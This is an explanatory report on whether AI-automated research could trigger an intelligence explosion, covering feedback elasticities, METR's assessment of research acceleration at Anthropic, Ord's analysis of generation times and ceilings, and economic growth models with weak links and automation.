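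Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so some acceleration is a realistic possibility. But nothing in the historical data supports a forecast that r would stay above 1 through a thousandfold or millionfold improvement.

### The three links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* deals with the problem of ability by splitting the feedback into three links. More research effort makes software more efficient. More efficient software makes AI more capable. More capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if

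r × (response of capability to efficiency) × (response of research effort to capability) > 1

The best-measured link is the effect of efficiency on capability. Each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency adds the same number.

There is hardly any evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they work out how large the response would have to be. With r at 1, doubling efficiency must roughly double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

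The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, whereas research effort includes chips. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

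This conclusion depends heavily on r. The table repeats their calculation with other published estimates of how fast efficiency grows, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be more than enough. But if staff overstated their productivity and AI had only doubled it, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, too little in every row of the table. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has sped up, r would be lower than the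 table suggests unless efficiency growth sped up as much.

Recent gains in AI capability have probably increased research effort more than earlier gains did. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did nothing for AI researchers, but going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them a good deal. The effect could therefore be much stronger for the most recent of the sixteen data points than the average across all of them, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

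### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Even if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1, it may not stay above 1, because AI helps more with some parts of model training than with others. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each cost £50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut the cost of that process to almost nothing, training still costs about £50 million. Efficiency has doubled, but further improvements to the same process save almost nothing, so the acceleration stops until AI can improve the other process as well.

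Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. AI is likely to begin with this kind of work, because a program can check at once whether new code runs faster, whereas finding out whether a new model design is better may take weeks of training. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to how far an acceleration will go.

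The gains may also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad capabilities accelerate only if efficiency accelerates and keeps improving them. For example, efficiency accelerates if each 1 per cent improvement speeds up the search for further improvements by 1.1 per cent. But if each 1 per cent improvement also reduces the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent, growth in broad capabilities slows down. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising code, but medicine and management also required data that nobody had collected.

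Narrow progress might still lead to broader progress. An AI working only to raise its test scores could discover a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help in almost every kind of work. But a company could easily mistake rapid progress on tests for progress on everything, since the tests mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark.

### How much AI helped with AI research in 2026

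The most careful measurements of productivity come from outside the AI companies. METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers did randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without. AI made them 19 per cent slower, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

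AI does much more inside the companies. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues also report a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This matters because poor judgement about what to try next is one of the main reasons AI might not be able to replace the last human researchers.

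In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the index he extrapolated could follow an S-shaped curve and level off well short of 100 per cent.

The bottleneck formula in Benjamin Jones's model implies that if AI did 26 per cent of research work, research could become at most 1.35 times as fast if nothing can substitute for the rest of the work, or 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is one half. A bigger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI that helps people with the work they still lead.

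Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In September the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, judged the company's results on real research tasks to be flat. OpenAI's later figures showed that its agents' success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both may be right, because agents could complete more of the short tasks researchers give them without solving the problems that hold up a research project.

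### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, with access to internal data, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

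METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models account for part of this speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it launched Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

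The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older models scored below their actual ability, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only scores catching up with ability. The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on other tasks.

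METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress even if AI did not help find them. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

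Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect in informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its own trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge the effect of AI.

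Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is more compatible with a twofold gain for the company than it seems. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, multiplying it by 12 raises total effort about 2.3-fold. If λ is 0.6, that makes progress 1.6 times as fast. METR's figures imply a similar speed-up of about 1.7, which is 80 per cent of the way from 1 to 1.9. The match may be luck, because nobody has measured λ or the labour share well, but the calculation shows how duplication and a shortage of chips could offset most of a twelvefold gain in labour.

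The polls also bear on the 15 per cent threshold. If productivity really doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newer model, and the newer model scores less than about five points higher, the productivity gain per point would exceed the threshold, up from the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But their threshold applies to total research effort. If labour makes up only a third of that effort, the same doubling would exceed the threshold only if the newer model scored less than two points higher.

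Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its published August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a higher figure as plausible. METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

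### What a doubled pace implies

A company can double its pace of progress even if r is below 1. In the earlier example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so r is 0.8. If a new generation of AI suddenly multiplies research effort by four, progress becomes 2.3 times as fast. If AI does all the research from then on and effort grows in proportion to efficiency, ideas get harder to find slightly faster than effort grows. The first year or two would look much like the start of an explosion, but the pace would slowly decline and return to its original level after eight more doublings of efficiency.

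METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, so it infers a significant risk that the acceleration will get stronger. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Most of the speed-up so far has come from AI that assists researchers, but the model's simplest form of feedback begins only when AI can replace them.

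Anthropic has meanwhile kept adding chips, so even a further rise in its pace would not show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Outsiders would need to know how much of the rise came from better AI, and Anthropic largely withheld that information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

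## How fast an intelligence explosion could run and what would slow it

If r stayed above 1 and AI did all the research, AI capability in the simplest models would reach infinity on a definite date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a growth curve that gets there after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he also wrote that intelligence cannot be infinite and called his equations "intended for illustration only". But such a curve also passes every finite level on the way, and it passes the highest ones in quick succession just before the end, so growth of that kind would leave people very little time to react.

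In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out the conditions under which AI would follow such a curve. He concludes that they are harder to meet than the simple models suggest, mainly because every improvement takes time to make and put to use.

### When growth reaches infinity

Let f(A) be the speed at which capability grows when it stands at level A. In the growth equation at the start of the report, f(A) is k × A^p. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up all these times, from the starting level A₀ upwards, gives

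time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero at every level of A, because A would stop growing for good at any level where the speed fell to zero.

When p is 2, the total time is 1/(k × A₀). The singular curve in the table of five curves had an A₀ of 2 and a k of 0.1, so it reached infinity after 5 periods.

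If f(A) is instead proportional to A × log A, the integral is proportional to log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so A never reaches infinity. A still grows very fast. With the starting values in that table, it squares itself about every 2.5 periods, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after 50 periods it would have more than 300,000 digits.

Ord thinks AI could plausibly grow super-exponentially without becoming singular if A is the number of AI researchers and each one learns a little from all the others, so that everyone's output rises with the logarithm of the total. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Raising log A to any power above 1 makes the curve singular, and a little duplication among the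 researchers could make it slower than exponential. If AI improved continuously, growth within this range would be an unusual case.

### Progress comes in rounds

AI improves in steps, because a company has to train a model and put it to work before that model's research can go into the next one. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, but a step in AI development can last for months.

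Growth in steps differs greatly from continuous growth mathematically. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A². A is 6 after one round, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Under the continuous version of the same rule, A would reach infinity halfway through the first round. In rounds, A never becomes infinite if every round takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large.

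A singularity therefore requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop in which AI produces better AI. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that round adds to A. His theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

∑ Tₙ is finite and ∑ ΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their total gain has to be infinite. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many ever-shorter steps.

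Greatly exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if A grows by an astronomical factor in every round. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times add up to about 100 years. A then reaches infinity in about a century, even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

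This is why Ord warns against relying on doubling times, which most reports on AI progress use. Suppose each round takes a year in the example that went from 2 to 6, 42 and 1,806. The average doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first round to 2.2 months in the third. Someone who saw only the doubling times might expect them to reach zero on a definite date, but every round still takes a year and there is no singularity.

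Even smooth progress would involve a delay between having an idea and benefiting from it. A defender of the continuous models could argue that progress at a large company is nearly smooth, because thousands of people and AI agents make small improvements all the time instead of working in neat rounds. Ord also considers a continuous equation with such a delay, in which today's speed depends on AI's capability some fixed time ago. Its solutions can be super-exponential, but they can't be singular unless the delay shrinks towards zero.

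### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 in which the rounds do get shorter. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years, and people did the work behind each doubling. Suppose that AI takes over this work and runs on the computers it improves. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

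2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that this does not require doublings. Infinitely many generations of computers still fit into a finite time if generation n is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Thinking is only one step in making a faster chip, though. The design has to go to a factory, where an advanced silicon wafer spends roughly three months going through hundreds of processes. Even if the researchers thought infinitely fast, each round of improvement would take at least that long unless the factory sped up too. A new kind of chip may need new machines, and a new factory takes years to build. Someone then has to install the chips and supply them with power. Past doublings also needed more and more researchers and money, and physics limits how fast a chip can get.

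The table gives computing speed in Solomonoff's example, as a multiple of the starting speed, for different minimum lengths of a round.

| Shortest possible round | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 | infinite | none | none |
| One month | 4 | 64 | about 262,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| Six months | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| One year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
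| Two years (no feedback) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Any minimum length for a round removes the singularity, and growth becomes exponential once the rounds reach it. But with a minimum of one month, speed still rises about 4,000-fold between the fourth year and the fifth. The length of the minimum would matter far more to people living through that year than the fact that one exists.

Rounds of improvement could be much shorter in software than in chips. Eth and Davidson considered AI that makes the training of its successor a little faster each time. They did not suggest that rounds could keep shrinking forever, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. He says that a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades and a better method for the first stage of training might take months, while an AI could rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model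 its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a better scaffold can improve the same model only so much, so the fastest kinds of improvement probably run out soonest. If so, the slower ones would determine the speed of most of the intelligence explosion.

### What is it that explodes?

According to Thorstad, the first step in stating any hypothesis that AI capability might grow without limit is to name the quantity that is supposed to accelerate. Intelligence is an awkward measure, because people disagree about what to include in it and what it would mean for one system to be twice as intelligent as another.

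Chess ratings illustrate the second problem. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct, so Thorstad's evidence of merely linear gains in chess depends partly on the choice of scale.

Ord shows that the choice of scale matters less for singularities than for other kinds of growth. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Someone who uses Elo points, a logarithmic scale of odds, will therefore agree with someone who uses odds about whether growth is singular, though they may disagree about whether it is super-exponential.

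This agreement fails when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once in 10 hours of work on average, and its makers improve this to once in 100 hours and then once in 1,000. Its chance of getting through an hour's task without a mistake rises from about 90 per cent to 99 and then 99.9 per cent. If the time between mistakes went to infinity, the chance of success would reach 100 per cent, which is not impossible and would not require the system to become any cleverer.

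METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, is a measure of this sort. METR's current tasks only go up to about 16 hours, but Ord's point would hold even with an endless supply of longer ones. A system with an infinite time horizon would be fully reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

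Efficiency, which most of the economic models use for A, has a similar weakness. Ord doubts that present methods would master fields without checkable answers, even with unlimited computing power, because AI would still have no way to tell good answers from bad ones. Efficiency could therefore rise sharply while AI still performed worse than people in those fields.

### Where capability could level off

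Writers on intelligence explosions often imagine that AI would improve until it reasoned perfectly. Ord thinks it might stop much earlier, and he distinguishes several kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments, could still lose a game that was unfair to it, and could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead.
- Resources are limited. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
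- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on.
- Training data may lack what AI needs to learn, particularly skills that people cannot put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have some weakness that stops it before any of these limits matter.

The ceilings on chips and neural networks differ from the others because a good enough inventor could get past them by switching to another technology. Whether AI could do so before it stalled would depend on how good an inventor it had become by then. Two explosions that began with different systems might therefore end at quite different levels.

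The data ceiling bears most directly on what a superintelligence could do for the rest of us. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. To run a large company, it would need to know how people there behave in a crisis, and some crises happen only once in ten years. He guesses that a superintelligence could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Copies could share what they learned, but they would still have to wait for rare events to happen before learning from them.

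A ceiling is also hard to see from below. In the simplest equation for levelling off,

rate of change of A = k × A × (1 − A/K)

If AI capability follows a logistic curve, its growth rate at 1 per cent of the ceiling is only 1 per cent lower than it would be without a ceiling, a difference no existing measure of AI progress could detect. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is 10 per cent lower, and capability has little more than three doublings left.

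### From human speed to machine speed

Putting the minimum generation time and the ceiling together, Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases.

| Who does the research | Length of a round | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely people | Steady, at human speed | Exponential |
| AI takes over more and more | Falls towards machine speed | Super-exponential |
| AI alone | At its minimum | Exponential, but much faster |
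| AI alone, near a ceiling | At its minimum | Slows down and levels off |

In this account, the super-exponential phase is a transition between two exponentials, like a car accelerating from one steady speed to another. Models with a singularity might describe the first part of the transition well but fail as the rounds approach their minimum.

The third phase depends on the assumption that every round improves A by the same percentage. Ord calls this plausible but does not defend it at length, and he allows for other patterns. In the model with λ and β from the previous section, the percentage stays constant only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, each round of fixed length brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth remains super-exponential but not singular. If r is below 1, the percentage gains shrink and growth slows well before AI reaches a ceiling. The value of r therefore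 matters even after rounds stop getting shorter.

According to Wiblin, Ord finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen, partly because programming may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and occasionally invent a new approach, and Ord has not seen AI do either well. He gave the interview in July, and METR reached a similar judgement about what AI could do on its own in its later study of Anthropic.

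He still regards a temporary speed-up as one of the biggest issues in AI. If research followed the same course ten times as fast, a year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace, and a company one year behind the leader would be behind by that much. Governments normally learn from small accidents with early versions of a technology, and in such a year they might not get the chance.

### How large a software explosion could be

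Davidson and Houlden's simulation is also the most detailed estimate of how large an explosion could be. They measured size in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which came from chips and software together. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that better software alone would deliver more than three years of such progress in less than a year, and about 20 per cent that it would deliver more than ten.

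By Ho and Whitfill's estimates, computing power and software efficiency together grow about 11-fold a year. Three years' worth of growth is roughly 1,400-fold, and ten years' worth is nearly 30-billion-fold.

Ord's generation time makes ten years of progress in one year look much harder to reach than three. If each round takes three months, each of the year's four rounds would have to make software about six times as efficient to deliver three years of progress, and about 400 times as efficient to deliver ten. With one-month rounds, the gains would have to be about 1.8-fold and 7-fold. Short rounds may be possible, because a company can make some improvements without training a new model from scratch. But no single round so far has produced anything like a 400-fold gain.

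The limit on software progress in the simulation is even less certain than the speed. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before reaching its limits. Davidson arrived at this range by asking various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much, and other people then reviewed the answers. The brain shows that its own level of efficiency is possible, but nobody has an example of anything more efficient.

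When commenters on the Forethought paper objected that this range was too narrow, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. If the range also extended downwards, it would put more probability on small ones too. The 60 and 20 per cent figures are best read as a summary of several people's guesses, worked through consistently.

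Software could also reach its limits without ending the acceleration. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe two more feedback loops. AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more factories to make them. Each loop has its own limits, so one could continue after another had stopped. But each round of improvement takes longer in the later loops, going from weeks or months for software to years for factories. A software explosion might therefore end within a year or two, and capability might then rise slowly for some time before the new chips arrived.

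### Why early data cannot settle it

Suppose that A's growth rate rises from 10 per cent in one month to 20 and then 30 per cent in the following months. In the simplest equation, a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity. But if this pattern continued, A would grow roughly in proportion to

e^(0.05 × t²)

where t is the time in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year, and it would never become infinite.

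The blow-up condition covers every level from the starting point to infinity, but data cover only the levels AI has already reached. If growth followed a singular curve until A reached 1,000, then became exponential because the rounds had hit their minimum length, every measurement taken before that point would fit the singular curve perfectly. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because returns could look disappointing for years and then improve, for example once AI learned to do the last task that still required people.

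Ord still treats it as some evidence for an explosion if a 1 per cent rise in capability has recently raised the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent, and as some evidence against one if the response was smaller. But if the true value of r is near the borderline, as it may well be, tiny differences can change the outcome.

He also suggests looking at whether the response to each gain in capability is getting stronger or weaker, and at how quickly the generation time is falling and how much further it could fall. He proposes that governments might require AI companies to report the generation time, both for the first stage of training and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could come from shorter rounds or from larger gains in each one. If the company had cut its rounds from six months to three,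 we would want to know what still takes three months and whether better AI could speed it up.

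## Whether faster research produces faster economic growth

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, most people will benefit only when it leads to more or better goods and services. Economists measure these by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. American GDP grows by about 2 per cent a year. Forecasts of AI's effect on that rate range from almost no change to infinite growth within decades, although most of the forecasters use similar equations.

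More research may not be enough to raise growth for long. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that American productivity doubles only about once for every three doublings of research effort. If AI raised cumulative research effort a thousandfold, about ten doublings, the economy would become roughly ten times as productive, but growth would slow again unless research effort kept multiplying. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory, conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself, whereas automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise it dramatically.

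### When machines can replace workers

Growth models usually start from an equation such as

Y = A × K^⅓ × L^⅔

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is human labour and A is productivity, which rises as people find better methods. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent. A bakery with ten ovens and one baker gains little from an eleventh oven. As a country accumulates capital, each further machine adds less, until all its investment goes on replacing what wears out. Growth then depends on better methods and more workers, and nobody can order more workers from a factory.

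If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, a factory could supply labour too. The equation becomes

Y = A × K

and doubling the machines doubles output. If an economy invests a share i of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, then

growth rate = i × A − d

The growth rate no longer depends on K, so growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses realistic starting values: capital worth 2.5 years of output, investment of 20 per cent of output, and wear of 5 per cent of capital a year. At those values, A is 0.4 and growth is 3 per cent a year, much the same as today. Replacing workers therefore prevents the slowdown but doesn't by itself cause explosive growth.

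The explosion in growth comes from better machines. If new ideas double A to 0.8, growth rises to 11 per cent, and if they double A again, growth rises to 27 per cent. If people also invested half of output instead of a fifth, growth would reach 75 per cent.

Output can also fund research, so more machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines. In this simple model, growth is singular even if ideas get much harder to find, because the research budget grows faster and faster. The rate of change of A ends up proportional to A², as on the singular curve with p = 2. Only an input that output can't buy, such as land, or a task that machines can't do would prevent this.

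A small version of the loop already exists. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring an AI company more revenue, which it spends on more chips to make even better models. This can speed up AI without visibly affecting national GDP.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, estimates how quickly physical production could grow. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year using today's manufacturing technology. Much later, machines the size of bacteria might double in number in days or weeks, as some living things do.

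If machines copied themselves once a year and all output went into new machines, A in the equation above would be about 1. That is two and a half times the present figure, which includes houses and roads that robots could do without for a while.

During the Second World War, the United States roughly doubled its production of military aircraft each year, from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. But aircraft makers took workers, aluminium and factories from other industries, and the economy as a whole did not double over the same period. In an industrial explosion, the mines and power stations would have to grow as fast as the robot factories.

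The number of robots is still growing much more slowly than that. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years.

Growth in physical production may start slowly but be harder to stop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 80 per cent that producing more chips would be enough to sustain accelerating AI progress, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 50 per cent for better software. These are subjective estimates, but their order makes sense because a second chip factory is about as useful as the first, whereas good ideas usually become harder to find.

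### Weak links

The main argument against explosive growth goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They divided production into many tasks and assumed that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the scarcest tasks limit total output.

Suppose each resident of a care home needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of nursing a day. The time for paperwork halves every ten years, while the time for nursing stays the same. The total falls from 2 hours to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. The same staff can look after 33 per cent more residents after the first decade, but the second decade adds only 20 per cent and the third 11 per cent. The gains shrink even though paperwork keeps getting faster at the same rate, because nursing rises from half of the working time to 89 per cent.

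Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Aghion and his colleagues concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result: AI could in principle lead to a singularity, but the sectors hardest to improve keep growth within bounds.

Automation can still keep growth steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, leaving people to concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. Growth can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research. In later models, it can also explode while people still do some tasks, if automation spreads fast enough.

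Jones and Tonetti looked for this pattern in American data. They estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even though the machines kept improving. Information technology also fits the pattern, because computers have spread widely since the 1980s, but their prices fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent.

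Jones and Tonetti's study is weakest in how it measured automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If automation actually advanced at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their minimum figure for how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### What automating some tasks would add

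Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one half, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Half of all paid work accounts for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity at that work would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

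These gains are so small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. A programmer whose work became free would stop contributing. If the people and machines that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), as in Benjamin Jones's formula for research. The table shows how many times larger GDP would be under each assumption.

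| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The true figures probably lie somewhere in between, since some programmers would make poor nurses. On either assumption, most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that the large gains come late, because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the dangers may come early, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

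### How close the economy is to an explosion

In their simulations of future growth, Jones and Tonetti let people move to other tasks and machines take over research. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines in every industry improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would exceed 6 per cent by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes would become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always required people.

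The difference between these futures depends mainly on a number they call Φ, which works like p in the growth equation. In their main version of the model, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Its value is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

where h is how fast people themselves become more productive, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth rate of output. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5 per cent, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 per cent. With x at 1.7 per cent, as in American business, Φ is just under 1. With x at 4 per cent, as in computers, it is about 2.

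If x were 2 per cent instead of 1.7, Φ would be about 1.1. Based on historical data, the economy is therefore close to the borderline, although an explosion just past it would take a very long time. I think this makes x more informative than any of the dates in the simulations.

Critics of the model mostly expect x to rise much further. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he or she expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows for. Bayesian Investor quotes 13 per cent by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, which is higher than in the March draft of Jones's paper with Tonetti, though the numbers in that draft were provisional.

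### Forecasts from a slight gain to a singularity

The best-known simulation of fast growth is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Investment buys chips and AI research, which determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model includes some bottlenecks between tasks, yet in its default scenario the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. World growth has recently been about 3 per cent, so that forecast is almost certainly wrong.

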